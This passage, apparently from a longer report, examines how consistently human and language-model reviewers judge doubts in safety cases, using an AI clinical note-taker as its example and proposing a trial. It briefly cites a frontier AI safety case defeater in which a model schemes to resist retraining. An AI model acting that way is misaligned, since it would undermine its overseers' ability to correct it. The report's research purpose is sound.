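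Nobody can calculate a meaningful kappa here, because there is no fixed list of places where reviewers could have found a fault but didn't. The overlap between reviewers can still be used to estimate the total number of faults. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking and releasing the animals they catch, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same reasoning for the whole-airspace case gives 10 × 8 / 4 = 20 faults, of which the reviewers together found 14. This estimate is rough because it assumes that every fault is equally easy to notice. If some are harder to notice, the true number is probably higher.

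Reviewers can report different faults without disagreeing about them. When the reviewers compared notes, they reached a consensus on which of their comments identified real fallacies, so much of the difference between them was probably in what each had noticed. Greenwell and colleagues suggest that reviewer A found a greater variety of faults because A had more experience with logic and argumentation. People and software may differ in a similar way. In Viger's study with practitioners, about 23% of the defeaters came only from the people and about 30% only from the language model.

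Under Assurance 2.0, a single open defeater leaves the top claim unsupported. If two reviewers mostly notice different faults, whether a case counts as finished can depend on who reviewed it.

### Seriousness and the final decision

There is much less evidence about how consistently people judge a doubt's severity. *Defeater Cards* proposes a form with fields for severity and likelihood, but doesn't test whether two people would fill them in the same way.

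Reviewers could use the same evidence and definitions and still rate a doubt differently. For example, the clinic's pharmacist checked 200 signed notes for discontinued drugs and found none. One reviewer might call the remaining doubt minor because the pharmacist found no errors, while another might call it significant because the check couldn't rule out errors in 15 notes a week.

There is even less evidence on whether reviewers agree about final decisions. Greenwell's two reviewers agreed that the radioactive waste case was the most convincing of the three, although they found few of the same specific faults. This may mean that people can reach the same overall view for different reasons. But two people choosing at random would also agree a third of the time. The reviewers were only ranking arguments and did not have to decide whether to build the waste store.

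The external review of Google DeepMind's case doesn't show whether reviewers agree either, because one team wrote the review together and no second team examined the same case. One person's judgements may also change over time. The master's students in the experiment that Graydon and Holloway found also departed from their own earlier judgements.

These gaps matter because the last two questions have the most direct consequences. The officer can rewrite a doubt if reviewers disagree about whether it is well stated, but if they disagree about whether the clinic may go on using the software, patients are exposed to a risk that one reviewer considers too high.

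### What practitioners rely on

Most people who work on assurance cases rely on this kind of judgement. In structured interviews, 19 practitioners with experience of real cases described how they assess confidence in an argument. All used review, 12 used defeaters, and 13 disliked quantitative methods. Interviewees also named subjectivity as a barrier to assessing confidence.

Their distrust of numbers is understandable. Hobbs points out that someone can calculate a confidence of 78.73662772635% from estimates such as "about 60%" and "about 75%", which makes the result look far more exact than it is. But avoiding numbers doesn't make judgements consistent. The marks for "what", "where" and "why" stood for verbal descriptions, and the reviewers disagreed mostly about what one of those descriptions meant. Two people who both write "moderate confidence" may be further apart, without anyone noticing,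 than two who write 60% and 75%.

The interviews show what practitioners say they do, but not how often two of them would reach the same conclusion about the same case. Measuring that would require giving both of them the case.

### When agreement is a bad sign

High agreement wouldn't prove that reviewers were right, because they may share a bias. If everyone on a review team expects the system to be safe, they may all overlook the same doubt and agree perfectly.

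The notation used for an argument might contribute to this. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes an experiment on whether notation influences the structure of the safety arguments people write. In 2019 Hobbs cautiously cited the experiment as "some evidence" that Goal Structuring Notation leads to confirmation bias, because the analyst sets out to find an argument that the system is safe. By then Hobbs had adopted a method in which people look for doubts. The experiment was about how people build arguments, so it doesn't show whether reviewers who read one notation agree more than those who read another.

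Agreement between reviewers can be misleading, as it was at BlackBerry QNX. The company's auditors made six favourable decisions in a row, but each time they had read an argument written to show that the product was safe. All six arguments had missed problems that came out once the company asked its engineers what doubts they had.

Disagreement can also be useful. The two readers of the European airspace cases found more faults together than either would have found alone, because they noticed different things. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins suggest in *Safety Cases* that researchers could study how far safety cases work by improving engineers' understanding of their system. If that is a large part of a safety case's value, an argument between two reviewers about whether a doubt applies may be more useful than two identical scores.

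It helps a clinic if reviewers who are looking for doubts notice different ones. But large differences between reviewers are a problem when they are deciding whether to accept a known doubt, because the result then depends on who was on duty.

### No test with field reports

None of these studies used complaints, incident reports or observers' notes. Viger's reviewers rated defeaters from a language model, and Greenwell's reviewers found faults by reading arguments. The defeaters in Gohar and colleagues' taxonomy, which they call "real-world", come from published safety arguments and their own work on drones, not from people who use the systems.

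We can only guess whether reviewers would agree more or less about field reports. Specific details should help. If an observer gives the date of a consultation and attaches the draft, two reviewers can check the same document to see whether it lists the interpreter's cough among the patient's symptoms. Because the doubt is then about a particular event, reviewers have less room to argue over whether it is too generic.

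Reports also leave things out, which is likely to make agreement harder because reviewers may fill the gaps differently. One may trust the nurse because she works the evening shift, while another may doubt her, knowing that she opposed the software from the start. Assessors of suspected drug reactions also work from single, incomplete reports, but they at least have agreed categories and criteria for judging how likely it is that the drug was the cause.

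No agreement study has examined how people turn a remark into a defeater, which must happen before anyone can rate it. One officer might record the remark "they just sign them when it's busy" as *Unless clinicians sign notes unread on busy evenings* and attach it to the inference from the simulated study. Another might write *Unless the clinic has too few staff in the evenings* and put it under the overall safety claim. Reviewers could give both entries the top rating for clarity without discovering that they came from the same remark. They would also probably disagree about how serious the remark is, because they would be thinking about different problems.

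A proper test would therefore start with the original wording of the reports. Researchers would give the same reports to several safety officers, who would write defeaters separately. They could then compare where each officer attached the doubt and what it challenged. Next, other reviewers would rate one agreed version of each defeater, so that differences in wording didn't affect their judgments of whether it applies, how serious it is and what the clinic should do.

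A single clinic would struggle to measure how well reviewers agree. Suppose two reviewers give yes-or-no answers about 30 reports, each says yes to half of them, and they agree on 21. Kappa is then 0.4, but with so few reports the 95% range would be roughly 0.07 to 0.73, or from almost no agreement beyond chance to very good agreement. With 300 reports and the same rate of agreement, the range would be about 0.3 to 0.5. Several clinics would have to pool their reports and remove details that identify patients and staff, while keeping the facts that reviewers need.

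More broadly, Habli and colleagues found very little research that evaluates safety case methods as a whole, and no research programme to test the claims people make for them. The obstacles they list include a shortage of public examples, companies' inability to share data, and the time and money such research takes. All these obstacles apply to field reports, which privacy makes even harder to share.

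## What could make reviews more consistent?

Two reviewers of the clinic's safety case may disagree about whether a doubt is well stated, whether it applies, how serious it is, or whether the clinic may keep using the software. A remedy for one disagreement may not resolve the others. Researchers have proposed several procedures for human reviewers and have begun to try language models as reviewers, but nobody appears to have tested either on field reports.

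### Reading in stages

Some reviewers disagree because they have understood the argument differently. A safety case can run to hundreds of pages, and reviewers may have to dig the argument out of them, which Tim Kelly calls "industrial archaeology". They may then comment on the presentation and never get to the reasoning. In 2007 Kelly proposed a review in four stages, which the GSN standard now uses. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, summarise the stages. The last column applies them to Report A, the nurse's remark about unread notes:

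| Stage | What the reviewer does | Report A |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Identifies the claims, the evidence and the links between them | Finds the step from the simulated study to ordinary work |
| Well-formedness | Looks for structural faults, such as circular arguments and unsupported claims | Checks that the nurse's doubt is attached to that step |
| Expressive sufficiency | Checks that the wording and accompanying documents make the meaning clear | Asks which evenings count as "busy" |
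| Criticism and defeat | Judges whether the premises are enough, and looks for defeaters | Decides how far unread notes weaken the step |

Each stage depends on the one before it and is harder. The first three should reduce disagreements that come from misreading the case, because two reviewers can usually settle those by looking at the same page. The fourth still relies on judgement. No published trial appears to show that reviewers who follow the stages agree more than those who don't.

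Setting acceptance criteria in advance could make the final decision more consistent. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) calls for a case to state what performance and level of confidence are acceptable, and why. If the clinic had written down before launch that at most one signed note in 1,000 may list a wrong drug, two reviewers with the same audit results would have less room to disagree. This advice is based on practitioners' consensus and experience, not on experiments.

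### Checklists

A checklist should reduce differences in what reviewers notice. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, suggest giving people checklists of defeaters as an alternative to asking a language model for them. There is little evidence that checklists make reviews more consistent. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński wrote a thirteen-item checklist after reviewing the infusion pump case, but did not test whether two people using it would find the same faults.

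The clinic could build its checklist from its own reports. After Report C, for example, it could add the question "Does the test sample include consultations in which a third person speaks?" But reviewers may stop looking when they reach the end of the list, and they would then agree more partly because they all missed whatever it leaves out. Asking them to search freely before using the checklist would preserve some of the variety in what they find.

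### Two reviewers, first apart and then together

In independent double review, two people judge the same material separately, compare their answers and record where they still differ. This should catch misreadings and combine what each reviewer noticed. The best recent evidence comes from a related task, judging proposals for AI safety research.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recruited ten AI safety researchers to score 135 proposals written by a language model. Four researchers scored each proposal separately. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues checked whether researchers from different pairs preferred the same one of two proposals. This is a better test than comparing two people who have discussed their scores with each other, since discussion can lead them to agree on a wrong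 answer.

The pairs agreed 53% of the time before discussion and 49% afterwards, both close to the 50% expected by chance, so discussion by itself did not help. Agreement was clearly above chance only for judgements that a researcher had made with "strong" confidence after the discussion, at 68%. For strong-confidence judgements made before discussion, it was 59%. The 68% comes from only 65 comparisons and the 59% from 76, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

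Agreement was also higher when a researcher saw a large difference between two proposals. Among strong-confidence judgements after discussion, agreement was 83% when the scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, though there were only 19 such comparisons.

Baig and colleagues could build a reliable test by keeping only the clear judgements, but a safety officer can't drop a doubt just because reviewers are unsure about it. The clinic could ask reviewers to rate their confidence in each judgement and use the ratings to decide where to collect more evidence. It can act on a doubt when both reviewers are confident that it is serious. If they are unsure, a pharmacist's audit will probably be more useful than a longer discussion.

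The officer should also record why reviewers disagreed. In the discussions that Baig and colleagues examined, some people had misread a proposal, while others had different views about whether a technique would work. Rereading the proposal settles disagreements caused by misreading, but differing views about a technique may remain after any amount of discussion, and the person who makes the final decision needs to know about them.

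The researchers had 90 minutes to score about 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, about ten minutes per proposal in total. A commenter on the forum LessWrong who discussed *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. More time might have produced more agreement, but the study didn't test that.

### A classifier trained on agreed ratings

Software can apply the same rule to every doubt, unaffected by fatigue. Rohlinger and colleagues used the human ratings described in the previous section to train a classifier that rates the "what" and "why" of a defeater as absent, generic or specific.

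The classifier first converts the text of each defeater into a list of 768 numbers that roughly represents its meaning. It then adds four facts about the defeater's relation to the assurance case:

- whether it refers to an identifiable element of the case,
- how similar its wording is to that element,
- how similar it is to the chain of claims from the top of the case down to that element, and
- how similar it is, on average, to the case as a whole.

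Rohlinger and colleagues trained the classifier mainly on defeaters that the two reviewers had given the same "what" and "why" ratings. They used 32 of these for the cruise control system and 42 for CERN's equipment, and added some artificial examples of the rarer ratings. They tested the classifier mostly on defeaters the reviewers had disagreed about, and report an average F1 score of 0.84. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the classifier's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds.

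That score is for a "general match" with the two reviewers, which apparently counts an answer as right if it matches either of them. The same classifier scored between 0.43 and 0.69 when compared with one reviewer at a time.

Matching at least one reviewer is easy when the two disagree. In the cruise control test set, neither reviewer gave any reason a 0, and if one gave a 1 and the other a 2, both scores count as right. The published totals and kappa imply that someone who gave all 42 reasons a 2, without reading them, would have matched at least one reviewer 40 times. The classifier did almost this, giving a 2 to 40 of the 42 reasons, and for CERN it gave a 2 to 46 of 50.

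The results look weaker when measured by kappa. For the "why" ratings, the classifier's kappa with individual reviewers ranged from −0.09 to 0.10. Rohlinger and colleagues describe this as an improvement on the reviewers' agreement with each other, but the test sets consisted largely of items the reviewers had disagreed on, so almost any third rater would have agreed with them more than they agreed with each other.

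A classifier that matched the agreed ratings perfectly would still have learned only what two people consider a well-written doubt, not which doubts apply. To test whether its ratings are valid, researchers would have to compare them with something the raters didn't decide, such as whether an investigation later confirmed each doubt.

The rule for "where" shows how such software could wrongly reject field reports. It searches for labels such as "Child Claim 9" and gives a 0 to a defeater that describes the place in words. The nurse's remark would fail until the officer added a reference to the diagram. The rule would be useful for reminding the officer to add one, but a missing reference is a poor reason to reject the remark.

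### Language models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues asked four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) to review four whole assurance cases. The cases covered a car's lane-keeping system, software that predicts the movement of other road users, a pump that lets patients control their pain relief, and a messaging server. At each of Kelly's four stages, each model reviewed each case five times with each of three kinds of instructions, which produced 960 reviews.

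The models gave each case a score from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). Their average scores were similar, between 2.5 and 3.75, but they agreed little on individual cases. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic similar to Cohen's kappa but for more than two raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 and was negative in nine of twelve comparisons. These figures are imprecise because there were so few cases, but they provide no evidence that the models were scoring the same qualities.

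Step-by-step instructions made the models' comments much more specific than a short prompt did, which often produced generic ones. The models' scores still hardly agreed, with average kappa rising only from −0.09 to about zero. A detailed procedure can evidently improve reviewers' explanations without making them reach the same verdict, and the same may be true of people.

One researcher judged how informative, coherent and useful each review was, after agreeing on guidelines with a colleague. DeepSeek-R1 did best overall. With step-by-step instructions and no example, its usefulness score was 1.55 for well-formedness and 2.7 for criticism and defeat, where 1 is best and 5 is worst. The models were therefore more helpful with structural faults than with finding defeaters, which the human raters also found difficult.

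The models also made mistakes on simple points. The pump case labels two goals G3, one about giving too much of the drug and one about giving too little, and only the second has a supporting argument. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported the missing support in one review, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both goals lacked evidence. All four models sometimes missed undeveloped goals and sometimes referred to elements that didn't exist. They also criticised cases for relying on documents the models hadn't been given.

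Yu and colleagues conclude that people still need to check the models' reviews. The researchers had no agreed list of the faults in each case, so they couldn't measure what share the models found.

### A panel made of one model

In the Delphi method, experts make separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own, usually over several rounds. This should reduce variation in judgements of likelihood, because people can correct estimates based on a misunderstanding. At the clinic, three clinicians could estimate how many evening notes go unread, read each other's reasons and estimate again. There is no direct evidence that the method makes judgements of defeaters more consistent.

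*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* replaces the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, each told to play one of 40 roles, such as an economist or a policy analyst. The copies estimate a probability, receive a summary of all the answers and estimate again. They stop when the standard deviation of their estimates falls below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final estimate gives more weight to copies whose answers changed less between rounds.

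The researchers first tried this on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters: its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. But good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster can tell which events are more likely to happen. If 30 of the 100 events happened, someone who said "30%" every time would be perfectly calibrated.

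They then applied the method to eight defeaters from a published template for a safety case about cyberattacks. Seven received probabilities between 62% and 73%. The eighth, that a model might scheme to resist retraining, received 19%. Over ten runs, the standard deviations were 4 to 7 percentage points, so the method is repeatable.

Nobody has checked whether these eight probabilities are right, and doing so would be hard. A Metaculus question has rules for deciding the answer, whereas the defeater "serious attacks may stay undisclosed" doesn't specify how many attacks or over what period. The clinic would have the same problem with *Unless clinicians regularly sign notes unread* until it decided what "regularly" means.

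Fifty copies of one model are also worth far fewer than fifty independent experts. If the errors of any two panel members have a correlation of ρ, then *n* members are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 50 members and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. The real correlation is unknown, but different job titles don't give the copies different training. The researchers themselves suggest that a mixed panel of people and models would be better.

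### The case against automating the work

Graydon and Lehman, of NASA, surveyed 14 works that proposed using language models to write or assess assurance arguments. Eight included a study of how well the proposal worked. Some studies tested a model's knowledge of the notation, some checked whether it could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written, and some compared models or prompts. Graydon and Lehman concluded in May 2025 that none of these studies had shown the proposals to be effective.

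They point out that the answers to quizzes about notation are in online manuals. The human-written examples came from papers that predate the models' training data, so a model may have been reproducing text it was trained on. Most examples were also small academic ones that omitted much of what real certification requires. Yu and colleagues' trial avoids only some of these problems. It included recent cases to reduce the risk of overlap with training data, but all its cases were published and had between 24 and 76 elements.

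Graydon and Lehman also object that supervising a model is a different task from writing or reviewing an argument, and nobody knows how well people do it. If a model drafts the clinic's defeaters, the officer has to notice which are wrong and what is missing, and may be tempted to think less. Testing the model alone can't show how well the officer and the model perform together, which is what matters.

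*People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025) approaches the same worry by distinguishing three situations. People may struggle and *therefore* produce a good case, because the effort makes them understand the system. They may produce a good case *despite* the struggle, without the effort improving it. Or they may struggle and fail. Automation would help in the second situation, but in the first it could remove the effort that made the case good. An officer who had to work out why the nurse's remark mattered will probably understand the clinic's weak points better than one who approved a ready-made entry.

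Bloomfield is less dismissive of language models than Graydon and Lehman are. In a small experiment, ChatGPT and Gemini each listed defeaters for the claims in a project report. The lists covered similar main risks, but each contained doubts the other lacked. Comparing them also revealed different assumptions about the scope of the case. Bloomfield found this useful as a second opinion, but the models found only the right general class of doubt and missed the specific one Bloomfield considered most important.

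Bloomfield also used the overlap between the lists to estimate the total number of doubts, much as ecologists estimate a fish population from how many tagged fish they catch again. The estimate was about 70 for the full lists and about 30 for the most important doubts. Bloomfield calls this speculative, partly because models trained on similar text aren't independent. They tend to find the same doubts, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

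In another experiment, Gemini Pro converted 285 claims from real safety cases into a simple formal language. It altered or lost the meaning of 36 of them (13%), often by dropping a qualification. If a clinic used such software to tidy its field reports, "clinicians sign notes unread on busy evenings" could become "clinicians sign notes unread", and investigators would not know to look at busy evenings.

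### Tests with newer models

All these trials used models from 2025 or earlier. Current models are much more capable and may no longer confuse two goals that share a label. No published trial appears to have asked a 2026 model to review an assurance case, so the closest evidence is again TASTE.

Baig and colleagues also tested whether 19 models, most of them from 2026, could predict which proposal an experienced researcher preferred in 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right 60% of the time when it used the most reasoning and 48% when it used little. The others did no better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would match the preferences 77% of the time, or 83% based on only the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

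Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. A clinic testing a model on its complaints could present them in several orders and treat any change in the ratings as a warning.

The result looks different when a task has a measurable outcome. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and measured how much computing they needed to reach a given score. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 used its experiments about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human experts did, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37.

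TASTE and TasteVal test different skills and different models, so the contrast doesn't prove that models are worse at judgement than at experiments. In TASTE, a model that disagreed with the researchers counted as wrong even if its preferred proposal would have led to better research. TasteVal judged models by the results of the experiments. A trial of safety case reviewers, human or machine, should likewise include known faults.

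### Two reviewers can miss the same thing

Suppose each of two reviewers finds 60% of the serious faults in a case. If their findings are independent, together they miss 16% of the faults (0.4 × 0.4) and agree on only 52%, counting those that both found or both missed. If instead they have the same training and blind spots, and so find the same 60%, they agree on every fault but together miss 40%.

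Making these reviewers more consistent would therefore make the review worse. The same applies to copies of a model. Running one model ten times shows how much its answers vary, but low variation may only mean that it makes the same mistake each time.

In Bloomfield's translation experiment, the model translated the formal versions of the claims back into ordinary language as a check. This revealed many losses of meaning. But if the first translation had wrongly turned "somebody performed a threat assessment" into "the threat assessment is adequate", the return translation would repeat the error. The formal version and the return translation would match, although neither was what the safety case claimed.

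A clinic could choose reviewers with different backgrounds, such as a nurse, an engineer and an interpreter, and have them search for doubts separately so that they find a wider variety. The reviewers could then all apply the same written criteria to the combined list, to make their decisions more consistent.

### A study with field reports

A trial could compare scores with defeaters. Researchers would collect perhaps 60 real reports about AI scribes from several clinics, removing names but keeping the original wording. They would write three safety cases for similar systems and plant ten flaws in each. Some reports would point to a flaw, some would be irrelevant, and some would be false. A few flaws would have no report, to test whether reviewers still look for problems nobody has reported. A separate panel would decide the correct answers before the trial.

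The researchers would randomly assign reviewers to one of two groups and give everyone the same cases, reports and time:

| | Score group | Defeater group |
|---|---|---|
| For each report | Rates its importance from 1 to 5 | Writes a defeater and attaches it to part of the case, or explains why not |
| For the case | Rates confidence in each main claim from 1 to 5 | Marks each defeater as eliminated, accepted or open |
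| At the end | Lists the flaws, and decides whether to continue, restrict or stop use | The same |

Reviewers would work alone. Each should see only one method, because someone who has learned to write defeaters may keep thinking that way when asked for a score.

The final task has to be the same because the researchers can't fairly compare agreement on five-point scores with agreement on where to attach a sentence. They should measure agreement on the decision and on which claims each report affects, and publish the raw percentages as well as kappa. They should also record the planted flaws each reviewer found, the false alarms, and the minutes taken, since a method that finds one more flaw but takes three times as long may not suit a small clinic.

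The number of reviewers the study needs depends on how small a difference it should detect. If reviewers' totals have a standard deviation of two flaws, the study needs about 17 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of two flaws out of ten. Detecting a difference of one flaw with the same probability takes about 64 people in each group. People with experience of real safety cases are scarce, so a first study could probably detect only a large effect.

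Language models could review the same material if the researchers kept it unpublished, so that it didn't enter the models' training data. A third group of people should review it with a model's suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. This would test how well people supervise a model, which Graydon and Lehman say nobody has studied. A week later, the researchers could ask all the reviewers what would make each case fail, to see whether those who had the model's help understood the cases less well.

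If the defeater group agreed more and found more flaws, the clinic would have a good reason to adopt the method. If it agreed more but found fewer, the procedure would probably have narrowed what people looked for. Researchers can only plant flaws they can think of, so a second version of the study should use old reports about systems whose faults investigators later confirmed. Reviewers should judge these reports using only the information available at the time.
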